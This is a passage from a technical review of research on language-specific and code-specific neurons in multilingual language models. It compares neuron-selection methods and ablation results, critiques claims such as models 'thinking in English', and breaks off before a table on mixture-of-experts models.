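The paper gives two conflicting figures for how concentrated the damage is. In the introduction, 2% of the neurons account for about 94% of the maximum loss across all four domains and all three models, but the average in the results section is 72%. The lower figure is more believable, because Chinese in Mistral, one of the steepest curves, reaches only about 92%, and the English curves would pull the average down.

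#### The same text for selection and testing

Armstrong and colleagues describe a single pool of 96 segments of 512 tokens for each language and mention no separate test set, so they seem to have chosen the neurons and measured the damage on the same text. Some of the selected neurons may respond to the subjects or phrasing of those segments, and silencing them would do less harm to other text. Zhao and colleagues and the September 2026 study avoided this problem by using different text for selection and testing.

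This probably inflates the damage, but it seems unlikely to produce an effect of 8.58 nats on its own. Choosing the neurons on half of the segments and testing on the other half would be an easy way to settle the question.

All the experiments also use a single random seed, so there is no estimate of how much the results vary. This matters little for on-target damage of 2 or 3 nats, but the off-target averages are small enough that another random set could change their sign.

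### The overlap method and what it does to accuracy

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) silences fewer neurons and also measures accuracy. The overlap method's single-language neurons make up 0.65% of Llama-3.1-8B, and mean-patching them damages the target language about twice as much as mean-patching LAPE's larger selection (1.20 versus 0.57 nats).

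The paper reports that silencing the overlap method's neurons does 4.9 times as much damage per neuron as silencing LAPE's on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on the translated sentences of FLORES. The 4.9 figure comes from calculating the damage per neuron in each language and then averaging over the languages. Dividing the total damage by the total number of neurons gives 3.3 instead. If the neurons are set to zero, the paper's way of averaging gives 2.4. The overlap method's neurons do more damage by all of these calculations, but the 4.9 figure favors the method more than the two alternatives do.

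The overlap method's advantage over LAPE also holds in other models. In Aya-23-8B, an instruction-tuned model trained specifically for many languages, silencing the neurons selected by the overlap method does 1.57 nats of damage on average, compared with 0.28 nats for those selected by LAPE.

Silencing more neurons also adds little damage in SmolLM3-3B. Relaxing the threshold increased the whole selection, which includes neurons assigned to several languages, from 3,885 to 12,444 neurons. The damage from silencing the single-language sets rose only from 1.47 to 1.64 nats, and their off-target damage stayed below 0.02 nats. Unlike the Chinese curve in Mistral, this curve flattens at a level where the model still predicts the language fairly well, so it is better evidence that the highest-ranked neurons matter most.

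The study measured accuracy on the Belebele reading test, with 900 questions per language, and the MGSM maths problems, with 250 per language. The table shows how much accuracy Llama-3.1-8B lost in each language when that language's neurons were mean-patched.

| Language | Neurons | Perplexity multiplied by | Points lost on Belebele | Points lost on MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 616 | 6.3 | 7.11 | 8.80 |
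| Vietnamese | 199 | 5.3 | 6.78 | not tested |
| Japanese | 247 | 4.9 | 6.56 | 15.20 |
| English | 188 | 4.3 | 6.56 | 12.00 |
| French | 780 | 3.3 | 5.00 | 11.60 |
| Indonesian | 915 | 1.8 | 2.44 | not tested |
| Chinese | 27 | 1.01 | 0.11 | −0.40 |
| Average | | 3.3 | 4.94 | 9.44 |

The average multiplier is e raised to the average rise in negative log-likelihood (NLL). Chinese loses almost nothing because the method assigns most Chinese neurons to a group shared with Japanese.

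Silencing a language's neurons modestly lowered Belebele accuracy in that language. The average fell 4.94 points from 47.0%, which is 22% of the intact model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Of 6,300 answers, 612 went from right to wrong and 301 from wrong to right, a difference far too large to be chance. Accuracy in the other languages barely changed.

### Why prediction suffers more than comprehension

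Spanish perplexity rises more than sixfold, but the model still answers most of the Spanish questions it could answer before. In the table, the languages that lose more in prediction also lose more on Belebele, apart from a tie between Japanese and English. However, the drop in accuracy grows much more slowly than the rise in NLL. Mean-patching LAPE's Chinese neurons raises NLL by only 0.33 nats and lowers Belebele accuracy by 3.33 points, while the overlap method's Spanish set raises NLL by more than five times as much and lowers accuracy by about twice as many points.

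Much of the gap probably comes from how Belebele is scored. For each of the four options, the researchers add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and they count the option with the highest total as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. Suppose the correct option and its closest rival each have five tokens, with totals of −10 and −12. If silencing makes every token of the language 1.2 nats less likely, the totals become −16 and −18. The correct option still has the highest total, although perplexity has more than tripled.

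But if the rival has only three tokens, its total falls from −12 to −15.6, which is still higher than the correct option's −16. Silencing can therefore favour short options, because the totals aren't adjusted for length. Some of the wrong answers may have nothing to do with comprehension, so the 4.94 points could overstate how much understanding the model lost.

The neurons' position also matters. Most of the overlap method's single-language neurons are in the last few layers, where the model is close to choosing a token and has presumably finished most of its work on the passage. The PLND experiments fit this. In Vicuna, silencing the selected units in the last two layers lowered the targeted languages' scores on reading questions by about a point, while silencing those in the first eight layers lowered them by about eight points.

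NLL also rises when a model predicts the right meaning in the wrong language. Suppose the intact model gives "chien" a probability of 0.5 in a French sentence, and the silenced model gives it 0.1 and moves the other 0.4 to "dog". The NLL at that word rises by 1.6 nats, although the two words for the right animal still have a combined probability of 0.5. The same thing seems to have happened in LLaMA-2 70B's Everest answer, which kept its meaning but drifted into English and the wrong script. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing probabilities among French words only. If most of the increase in NLL disappeared, the neurons would mainly control which language the model uses.

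MGSM falls between the two kinds of test because the model has to write out its reasoning at length in the language whose neurons were silenced, but only the final number is scored. A model that switched to English halfway through and still got the right answer would lose no points. The average loss on MGSM is 9.44 points, compared with 5.07 on Belebele for the same five languages.

The loss seems larger on tests that require the model to write more in the language. Summaries and graded answers got much worse, although different teams measured them with different neurons and models. Nobody has yet checked the pattern by running all these tests with the same neurons in the same model.

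### The English exception

English is an exception to the pattern, because LAPE finds far fewer neurons for it than for other languages, only 836 in LLaMA-2 70B. Tang and colleagues suggested that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. Their layer-by-layer counts for two smaller models lend this some support. In LLaMA-2 7B, where English makes up 89.7% of the training data, LAPE assigns 95 neurons to English and 583 to Chinese. In BLOOM 7B, where English makes up 33.7%, English still has the fewest neurons, but the gap with Chinese is much smaller, at 445 to 653. Indonesian, with 1.4% of BLOOM's data, has 2,823.

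The few English neurons that LAPE finds seem unimportant in most models. In Llama-3.1-8B, mean-patching all 61 barely changes the NLL on English and lowers the MGSM score by only 0.40 points. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports equally small rises in NLL for SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Aya-23-8B. Llama-3.1-70B is the only model in which patching LAPE's English neurons does noticeable damage, raising NLL by 0.23 nats.

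Mean-patching the English neurons identified by the overlap method does far more damage, 1.47 nats in Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.51 and 1.84 nats in the other four models. The 12-point drop on MGSM shows that the effect extends beyond next-token prediction.

The damage to English differs from the loss in French. Most of these neurons are normally quiet on English, and the damage comes from switching them on, so it doesn't show that they hold any English vocabulary or grammar.

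Zhao and colleagues conclude the opposite, that English has the most language-specific neurons. They infer this from how little the other languages' sets overlap with the English one. But PLND's English set can include neurons that every language uses, so its size isn't comparable with that of LAPE's English set. They also never silenced the English set, so no ablation result supports the claim.

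The shallow English curves that Armstrong and colleagues found would be expected if English relies mostly on neurons that the other languages also use. But their share score, like LAPE, misses neurons that are quiet only on English, so it is a poor test of whether English has neurons of its own. BLOOM would be a good model to test next. If English is the exception because it dominates the training data, the overlap method should find more neurons in BLOOM that are active mainly on English, and setting them to zero should do measurable harm.

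## Neurons shared between languages, and the shared middle layers

Some of the neurons a model relies on for one language can also serve another. About 25% of the neurons that Tang and colleagues found for Chinese and Japanese were shared by both languages, and silencing either language's neurons also harmed the model's performance in the other. They think this is probably because the two languages share many characters.

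LAPE can list the same neuron under several languages. The overlap method lists that neuron once, under a group of languages, which makes it easier to see how much of a language's set is shared. The table gives the counts for Llama-3.1-8B from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, with Qwen3-4B's percentages for comparison.

| Language | Single-language neurons | Multi-language neurons | Multi-language share | Same share in Qwen3-4B |
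|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 27 | 376 | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Japanese | 247 | 371 | 60.0% | 45.2% |
| Vietnamese | 199 | 148 | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| English | 188 | 76 | 28.8% | 64.1% |
| Spanish | 616 | 220 | 26.3% | 39.0% |
| French | 780 | 198 | 20.2% | 33.7% |
| Indonesian | 915 | 84 | 8.4% | 22.1% |

Of the 376 multi-language neurons for Chinese, 232 are shared only with Japanese. Mean-patching those 232 raised NLL by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese, which multiplies perplexity by about 3.5 and 2.5. Patching the 27 Chinese-only neurons raised NLL on Chinese by only 0.009 nats. The pattern is the same in Aya-23-8B, where patching the Chinese-only neurons raises NLL on Chinese by 0.25 nats, and patching them together with the multi-language neurons raises it by 2.36.

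French and Spanish seem to share much less, with 129 neurons in common, or 13% of the French total and 15% of the Spanish. But this depends on the selection rule. In the same model, the modified LAPE of Zhang and colleagues assigns 467 neurons to French and Spanish and only 407 to Chinese and Japanese. The overlap method accepts a French–Spanish neuron only if its activations in both languages are well separated from those in English and every other language in the comparison, and English is probably too similar to French and Spanish for many neurons to pass. Silencing the Spanish neurons in LLaMA-2 70B hurt French answers almost as much as silencing the French ones, so 129 may be an underestimate. However, averaged over the four most common groups, silencing the neurons that pass this stricter test does about seven times as much damage per neuron as silencing the groups found by modified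 LAPE.

Training data also affects which languages share neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, the most common group that includes English is English, French and Spanish. In Qwen3-4B it is English and Chinese, which the paper attributes to Qwen's heavy specialisation in Chinese.

### Related languages and neurons for several languages

A set of seven languages contains few close relatives, but *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B and three other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, about three-quarters of each language's set. Dutch and Afrikaans share 250, which is 77% of the Dutch set and 59% of the Afrikaans set. With this much overlap, it makes little sense to call a neuron "Swedish" just because it is in the Swedish set.

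Zhang and colleagues tested how much the shared neurons matter. They used MistralMathOctopus, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned to solve maths problems in ten languages, and sorted its neurons into language-specific, multi-language and general ones, which fire often in all ten languages. For each language, they silenced the language-specific neurons, then also the multi-language neurons, and finally the general neurons as well. They counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the answer was in the right language.

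Silencing a language's specific and multi-language neurons together harmed that language clearly more than silencing the specific neurons alone, and had no significant effect on other languages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a language relies mostly on these two kinds of neuron. But some of the extra harm may come from silencing more neurons. An average non-English language has 613 specific neurons and 2,006 multi-language ones, so silencing both kinds removes more than four times as many neurons as silencing the specific ones alone. Silencing about 2,000 random neurons instead of the multi-language ones would show how much of the extra harm comes from the number alone.

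The other languages were spared, which is a little surprising because by definition they use these neurons too. Zhang and colleagues explain that a language's multi-language neurons are shared fairly evenly among many other languages. If each of the 2,006 neurons were shared with only one of the nine other languages, each of those languages would lose about 223 on average. Many are shared with more than one, so the actual losses are larger. Another possible explanation is that these neurons fire for the other languages without being needed.

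### Script or language?

The neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese may respond to characters, since the two languages belong to different families. The seven-language comparison can't establish this, because the other five languages all use the Latin alphabet, so any neuron that separates Chinese and Japanese from the rest also separates non-Latin text from Latin text.

The overlap method makes this harder to interpret because it assigns each neuron to the smaller group of languages, so a neuron that fires on Latin letters in any language would count as a Chinese–Japanese neuron. Mean-patching that neuron on Chinese text could then do damage by switching it on, as with most of the English neurons. Setting the 232 neurons to zero instead would show how many of them are like this. Probably not all of them are, because zeroing LAPE's Chinese neurons, which do fire on Chinese, also harms Japanese.

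The alphabet can't explain other groups. The 129 French–Spanish neurons must respond to something that English, Indonesian and Vietnamese lack, such as vocabulary, grammar or word endings that French and Spanish share. Another 78 neurons belong to Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese, although Vietnamese uses Latin letters. They might reflect the many Vietnamese words of Chinese origin, or regional subjects that the three Wikipedias cover more than the others do. They could also be active in the other four languages and quiet in these three.

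Gurgurov and colleagues argue that script has a large effect on language-specific neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B they found 681 neurons specific to Chinese, 781 to Hindi and 1,492 to Tibetan, compared with about 380 for Swedish. They also found little overlap between the neurons for non-Latin-script and Latin-script languages, and suggest that complex writing systems require neurons of their own.

However, the choice of languages could produce the same counts. A neuron that fires equally often in six Germanic languages and nowhere else has a LAPE of ln 6, or 1.79, while one that fires only in Tibetan has a LAPE of zero. LAPE selects the lowest scores first, so it selects fewer neurons for languages with many relatives in the comparison than for those with few. Languages with non-Latin scripts also don't consistently have the most neurons. When the comparison has only seven languages, LAPE finds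 more neurons in Llama-3.1-8B for Indonesian (1,057) and French (822) than for Chinese (715). In BLOOM, too, it finds far more for Indonesian than for Chinese.

LLaMA-2 70B began its Everest answer in Traditional instead of Simplified Chinese characters. Because this is only one answer, it is weak evidence that script matters within a single language.

A proper test would hold either the script or the language fixed. Hindi and Urdu are very similar in speech but use different scripts, Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and software can convert Chinese text to the Latin alphabet. Suppose researchers silence neurons selected on Cyrillic Serbian. If the model's loss rises on Cyrillic Serbian and Russian but not on Latin-script Serbian, the neurons are specific to the script. If it rises on Serbian in both alphabets but not on Russian, they are specific to the language. Researchers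 would need to compare total loss over whole sentences, because the tokenizer would split the two versions into different numbers of tokens.

### How the neurons are distributed over the layers

In LLaMA-2 70B, which has 80 layers, Tang and colleagues report about 7,000 language-specific neurons in the second layer, about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, and over 1,000 in each of the last four. They describe the distribution as a skewed U. The second-layer figure overstates the number of distinct neurons because it is the sum of the lists for the seven languages (6,884 entries), which includes a shared neuron once for each language that shares it.

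The layer-by-layer counts also show a hump that doesn't fit the U shape. The total rises to about 760 around layer 60, falls to about 360 by layer 68, and then climbs again. The hump comes mainly from French, Spanish and Indonesian, which have between 109 and 211 neurons each in every layer from 54 to 64, while Chinese and Japanese have between 36 and 62. The order reverses in the last two layers, where Chinese and Japanese have more than 400 each and French, Spanish, Indonesian and Vietnamese have between 179 and 263. Perhaps Chinese and Japanese need more neurons there because the model has to choose among thousands of characters.

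To explain the U-shaped neuron count across layers, Tang and colleagues gave the model the same questions in several languages, recorded a vector for each question at each layer, and measured how similar the vectors of translations were. Similarity rises quickly in the first layers, peaks, and then gradually falls, roughly the neuron curve upside down. They conclude that the early layers bring the languages into a shared space and that the late layers turn the representations in that space back into the words of each language.

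The curve fits this account, but the evidence would be more convincing with a comparison to unrelated sentences. If any two texts have similar vectors in the middle layers, high similarity between translations doesn't show that the model represents their shared meaning.

LAPE's activity floor may also exaggerate the U. The floor is the same firing rate in every layer, but in Llama-3.1-8B gates are positive on 38% of tokens in the first layer, as few as 16% in the middle and 48% in the last, so it is harder for a middle-layer neuron to qualify. The shortage in the middle is still real, at least in this model, because the overlap method has no such floor and finds only 83 of its 2,972 single-language neurons in the eleven layers from the sixth to the sixteenth.

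### Does instruction tuning empty the early layers?

Armstrong and colleagues found a different distribution in their three models. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers, with no matching peak in the first layers, and the English neurons were spread evenly. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, the further training that taught all three models to follow instructions, moved the early processing of other languages into the shared representation.

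If they are right, base models, which haven't had this training, should still have an early peak. The table below shows the share of LAPE's neurons in the first and last sixth of the layers in five base models. An even distribution would put about 16% in each. The percentages are calculated from Tang and colleagues' layer counts for the first three models and from those in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* for the last two.

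| Base model | First sixth of the layers | Last sixth of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | 25% | 32% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 27% | 23% |
| BLOOM 7B | 0% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 49% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 13% | 48% |

BLOOM 7B has only one language-specific neuron in its first five layers, although it is one of the oldest models in the table and has had no instruction tuning. This count, by Tang and colleagues, doesn't fit their conclusion that such neurons gather at both ends of a model. Gurgurov and colleagues also found these neurons concentrated in the later layers of two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo. In Llama-3.1-8B, they are mostly in layers 17 to 28, with only small peaks earlier.

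Tuning doesn't necessarily remove the early peak either. MistralMathOctopus still has one after two rounds of fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues trained it further to bring its other languages closer to English, the number of specific and multi-language neurons in the early layers increased, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues would predict. Counting the neurons in one model before and after ordinary instruction tuning, with the same rule and text, would still be useful.

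Vocabulary size may be a better explanation. LLaMA-2 has only 32,000 tokens, so it breaks many non-English words into small pieces, and the early layers may need extra neurons to recombine them. BLOOM has about 250,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, so they can keep more words whole. But Mistral 7B also has a small vocabulary, and Armstrong and colleagues found its Spanish and Chinese neurons in the final layers. They used a different rule to select neurons, so their result is only limited evidence against this explanation.

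### The shared-middle hypothesis

Zhao and colleagues proposed a specific version of the idea that languages share the middle layers. They gave models questions in languages other than English and applied the logit lens, which converts the vector at each layer into its nearest tokens as if that layer were the last. The tokens were mostly non-English in the early layers, mostly English in the middle layers, and mostly non-English again in the final layers.

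"How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?", the paper that introduced PLND, proposes that a model converts a question into English, solves it in English, and converts the answer back. On this account, the attention blocks in the middle stage reason in English, while the feed-forward blocks supply knowledge from many languages. Part of the evidence is that the number of language-specific neurons falls in the attention blocks of the middle layers but stays steady in the feed-forward blocks. The steady feed-forward count conflicts with LAPE, which finds almost no language-specific neurons in the middle feed-forward blocks of LLaMA-2, possibly because PLND's count includes some neurons that every language uses.

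Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had also used the logit lens, in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, and according to Zhang and colleagues' summary, they found English in the intermediate layers. Armstrong and colleagues describe the finding as a mapping towards English "representational space". This is a weaker claim than saying that models solve problems in English, because a representation can be closer to English than to French without being English.

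Zhang and colleagues divide the model's processing into four stages, based on where each kind of neuron is common in MistralMathOctopus. Language-specific and multi-language neurons peak in the early layers, almost disappear in the middle layers, and peak again near the end. General neurons dominate the middle layers and are least common at that second peak. Their number then rises to its maximum in the last layer, which Zhang and colleagues speculate may be because all languages draw on one vocabulary. These counts suggest that languages share the middle layers, but not that those layers work in English.

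#### Evidence from ablation and sparse features

The PLND ablations in Vicuna support part of the hypothesis. Silencing another language's units in the early layers left English performance largely intact, but silencing its attention units in the middle layers damaged it. This would happen if languages differ mainly in the early layers and share the middle ones. It would also happen if the middle layers mattered equally to every language and had no particular connection with English.

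Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time, offer a different kind of evidence. A feature can combine the activity of many neurons, so it may isolate a language more cleanly than any one neuron does. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chou and colleagues, in which changing a single feature switched the output language with high accuracy while largely preserving the meaning, especially in the middle and late layers. This suggests that language and meaning are at least partly separate in those layers. They also cite Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), who found features tied to individual languages and lowered performance by removing them.

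#### Objections to "thinking in English"

The logit lens translates hidden states into tokens, so it can make a language-neutral layer look English. Suppose a middle layer's representation of a dog is language-neutral, but the vector scores 6 for "dog" and 5 for "chien" only because the output matrix has slightly larger entries for English words. The lens then makes "dog" about 2.7 times as likely as "chien". Such a bias is quite plausible because English is so common in the training data.

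Tang and colleagues have evidence for the special role of English that doesn't depend on tokens. For each language k they calculated the average vector vₖ of its texts at a given layer, and moved each text's vector h into the space of a target language c:

ĥ = h − vₖ + v_c

They then measured how similar the moved vectors were to those of the same texts in the target language. In LLaMA-2 70B, similarity was clearly highest when the target was English. In BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, several languages scored highly, including English and Chinese.

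This measure has a weakness too, if similarity means the cosine of the angle between two vectors, as it usually does. Adding the same long vector v_c to the vectors for two texts makes them similar regardless of the texts' content. For example, if the remaining parts of the two vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other and to v_c, the full vectors have a similarity of 0.8 when v_c has length 2 and 0.9 when it has length 3. English could therefore score highest partly because its average vector is longer. Comparing unrelated texts would show how much of the effect this explains.

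Ablating English neurons tests the strong version of the claim more directly. If a model solved French problems with its English-specific neurons, disrupting those neurons should harm its French. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, mean-patching the sets of neurons specific to one language in Llama-3.1-8B raised loss on the other languages by only 0.006 nats on average. The English set is one of seven, so its average effect can't be much above 0.04 nats unless patching some of the other sets improved prediction. Patching one language's set never lowered another language's score on the Belebele reading test by more than 2.40 points.

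A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the middle layers would use neurons active in every language, which no selection rule would assign to English. This is a fair reply, but the defender would have to give up the idea that the model translates a question and then processes it with English-specific machinery. They could still claim that the languages share a representation, which may be biased towards English.

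The central language may also depend on training. Zhao and colleagues report that Chinese LLaMA, a bilingual English and Chinese model, reasons and retrieves knowledge mainly in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. Together with the BLOOM result, this suggests that the middle layers tend to use whichever languages dominate the training data.

The Aya-Expanse models complicate this. They support 23 languages, yet Gurgurov and colleagues found English tokens in nearly all their layers. The target language was weakly present throughout and strongest near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo, which are more centred on English, the target language appeared mainly in layers 25 to 30. These results come from only six short questions per language, and a classifier had to identify the language of the tokens each layer produced, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

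### What alignment and further training change

If languages share the middle layers, training in one language might help others. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method that rewards a model for reasoning in other languages as it does in English. The model writes several answers to a question, and a translation system scores how closely each matches the model's English answer. Training then favors the closer matches.

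Training with only Chinese and German answers raised average accuracy on the MGSM maths problems from 57.8% to 63.6%. French rose from 56.8% to 69.2% and Swahili from 50.4% to 59.2%, although the training included neither. Training with Swahili and Thai instead raised Chinese to 68.4%, more than the 64.0% it reached when Chinese was one of the training languages. Much of the benefit isn't specific to the language of the training answers.

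The neuron counts changed similarly for all languages. After training with Chinese and German, those two languages had on average 37 fewer specific neurons and 232 more multi-language ones. The other languages had 36 fewer and 205 more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the new shared neurons help explain why untrained languages improved. This may be true, but the counts alone can't establish it. A direct test would be to silence only the neurons that became shared during training. If the explanation is right, the gains in French and Swahili should then disappear.

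Alignment changed the model's language neurons only slightly, with 95.6% of the language-specific neurons and 92.1% of the multi-language neurons staying the same. Most of the shift from language-specific to multi-language neurons came in the layers just before the last, while general neurons became more common in the middle layers and the last layer.

Sarasua and Saralegi (2025), in *Hizkuntzetarako neurona espezifikoak LLMetan?* (Basque for "Language-specific neurons in LLMs?"), compared Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-eus-8B, a version further pretrained on Basque text. Using LAPE with four languages, they found about 17% fewer Basque neurons in the adapted model and more neurons for English, French and Spanish, though Basque still had the most. The neurons were most numerous around layer 29 of 32 in both models.

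Sarasua and Saralegi infer that a language has fewer neurons of its own when the model is better at it. The drop in Basque neurons and the small number of English neurons both fit this. The rise in the other three languages is weaker evidence, because LAPE always selects 1% of the model's neurons, so a drop in one language leaves more of that 1% for the others.

Their ablation results are more informative. Zeroing the Basque neurons markedly affected Basque in the original model, but in the adapted model Basque was no longer the language harmed most. Zeroing the English neurons did not harm English most in either model. Sarasua and Saralegi propose that knowledge of a well-learned language spreads over a very large number of neurons, though they stress that this is a hypothesis. LAPE may also be missing neurons that Basque still needs, as it does for English. Running the overlap method on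 both models would show whether a model that learns Basque well gains neurons that are quiet on Basque and active on every other language.

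## Neurons for code and mathematics

Code uses different tokens from prose, much as a foreign language does. A Python file is full of brackets, indents and keywords that rarely appear in an encyclopedia article, so code is the strongest candidate, after natural languages, for having its own neurons. Mathematics is a harder case because much of it is ordinary prose with numbers in it.

Armstrong and colleagues selected their code neurons using MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Silencing these neurons hurt performance on code but had little effect on English, Spanish or Chinese. In Mistral 7B, the code set is one of the three whose on-target damage averages 1.63 nats. Damage grew more gradually with set size for code than for Spanish and Chinese, so code seems to depend less on a small group of top-ranked neurons.

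The code neurons were spread evenly over the layers, like the English neurons but unlike the Spanish and Chinese ones. This is possibly because programmers write keywords, variable names and comments mostly in English, so a model writing Python doesn't have to switch to another vocabulary in its last layers, as it does when writing Chinese.

### Neurons for single programming languages

MBPP contains only Python, so this experiment can't show whether the neurons serve Python or programming in general. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to eleven programming languages and English. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B, a LLaMA-2 model that Meta trained further on a code-heavy dataset. They selected the same number of neurons for each language, initially about 400, then set them to zero and measured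 perplexity.

In Llama 3.1, silencing a language's neurons mostly hurt performance in that language, and silencing more of them usually widened the gap between it and the other languages. The gap stayed small for C#, Java, C++ and HTML. C# and Java are also the two languages whose programs Llama 3.1 represents most like their equivalents in other languages. In CodeLlama, perplexity barely changed, and silencing more than 12,500 neurons, about 3.5% of the model, sometimes hurt performance more in the other languages than in the target.

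English was the only language for which CodeLlama had clearly selective neurons. Among natural languages, by contrast, silencing the English neurons that LAPE identifies usually has almost no effect. The difference probably arises because eleven of the twelve languages compared in CodeLlama were programming languages, so a neuron that fires on prose in any language would be classified as English-specific.

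In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) got much worse results from LAPE in the same Llama model. They tested whether the model could still write working programs, using 164 problems in each of five languages, with three attempts at each problem. Silencing LAPE's C++ set lowered the C++ score from 47.6% to 45.9%, a change well within the noise. Silencing the Python set lowered the Python score by 3.6 points and the JavaScript score by 14.9.

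The two studies may disagree because predicting files from GitHub and writing a short function are different tasks. LAPE's neurons for natural languages also looked better on perplexity than on multiple-choice tests of LLaMA-2 7B. In addition, Yin and colleagues compared fewer languages, and their "neurons" include units in the attention blocks.

They replaced LAPE with a score based on gradients:

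score = average of |activation| × |gradient of the loss|

This resembles attribution patching with a replacement value of zero, except that taking absolute values keeps helpful and harmful effects from cancelling. A unit counts as specific to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other. The table shows how many percentage points Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model built for programming, lost in each language when Yin and colleagues set these units to zero. The last column gives the loss in the target language when an equal number of random units were set to zero.

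| Silenced set | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript | Target, random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 39.0 | 18.3 | 7.9 | 12.2 | 12.8 | 6.1 |
| Java | 4.9 | 36.6 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Python | 4.3 | 16.1 | 32.9 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| Go | 3.7 | 10.4 | 5.5 | 67.1 | 6.1 | 13.4 |
| JavaScript | 7.9 | 2.4 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 18.3 | 3.7 |

Ablating each set of neurons does the most damage to that set's own language, and average on-target damage is about 5.5 times average off-target damage. The Python result is less convincing than it looks, because ablating random units did two-thirds as much damage to Python as ablating the selected ones.

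Silencing the C++ set also lowers Java's score by 18.3 points, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the syntax the two languages share. But silencing the Java set lowers the C++ score by only 4.9 points. The link between Python and JavaScript depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the Python set cut JavaScript's score from 40.9% to 9.2%, almost as large a drop as in Python itself, so the label "Python set" overstates how specific the set is to Python.

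Go has the most distinct neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing just 315 neurons cut its Go score from 34.8% to 4.3%, while no other language lost more than 9.2 points. A pass-or-fail test may exaggerate this effect. Go's compiler rejects any program with an unused variable or import, so a model that repeatedly made this mistake could fail nearly every problem. Sorting the failures by type of error would show whether this happened.

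Programming languages also seem to share representations in the middle layers. Yin and colleagues compared the vectors for the same program written in different languages and found them most similar around layers 8 to 15 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap method finds very few neurons for single natural languages in roughly the same part of that model. But unrelated programs might also have similar vectors in those layers. Kargaran and colleagues accounted for this by counting how often a program was closer to its translation than to any unrelated program. On this measure, the languages kept getting closer until just before the last layer. The translated programs had the same variable names and often the same comments, which makes them easier to match, so it isn't clear in which layers code is least tied to a particular language.

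### Maths scores without the code neurons

Armstrong and colleagues also tested their neuron sets on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems in English. The model had to write out a solution of up to 256 tokens. The table shows percentage accuracy on 150 problems.

| Silenced set | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
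| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Scores were 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 points lower with the code set silenced than with the random set silenced. With 150 problems, a score of around 30% has a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5. The three losses are 3.4, 5.8 and 3.2 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Qwen's loss is only 12.0 points relative to the intact model, because silencing the random set happened to raise its score.

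In Llama-3.2-3B, silencing the English set lowered the score by 13.3 points and silencing the Chinese set lowered it by 10.0. The English drop is 2.8 standard errors and is probably real, since the problems are in English. The Chinese drop is 2.0 standard errors. The table contains nine comparisons that don't involve code, and if they were independent, at least one difference of at least 2.0 standard errors would occur by chance about a third of the time.

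Silencing the Chinese set lowered Llama's score by 10.0 points and Qwen's by 1.3, but raised Mistral's by 0.7. Armstrong and colleagues explain these results by how much Chinese mathematics each model presumably saw in training. This is hard to believe, because Qwen is the model that specialises in Chinese and should therefore have lost the most. The difference between Qwen and Mistral is also far too small to mean anything with 150 problems.

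### Code and maths neurons in mixture-of-experts models

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, reported much larger losses in six mixture-of-experts models. Such models replace the single feed-forward block in most or all layers with many smaller blocks, called experts. A router sends each token to a few experts and takes a weighted sum of their outputs.

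For a neuron with gate activation gⱼ, up value uⱼ and output vector dⱼ, the score over a collection of text is

importance = √(Σ (p gⱼuⱼ)²) × ‖dⱼ‖

Here p is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert on a token, or zero if it sends the token elsewhere, and the sum runs over all tokens. This is PLND's measure for feed-forward neurons, except that it multiplies by the routing weight and combines the tokens. Suppose the router sends two tokens to an expert with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and the neuron's product gⱼuⱼ is 2.0 on the first and 1.0 on the second. The weighted values are 0.6 and 0.2, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.63. If dⱼ has length 1.5, the importance is 0.95.

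Zhou and colleagues scored neurons on 64 documents for each of nine kinds of text, including code, written maths solutions and multiple-choice maths and science questions. They then zeroed the highest-scoring 10% of neurons in every layer for one kind of text at a time. The table gives the range of test scores across the six models, in per cent. For the two maths tests, the last column covers both maths sets.

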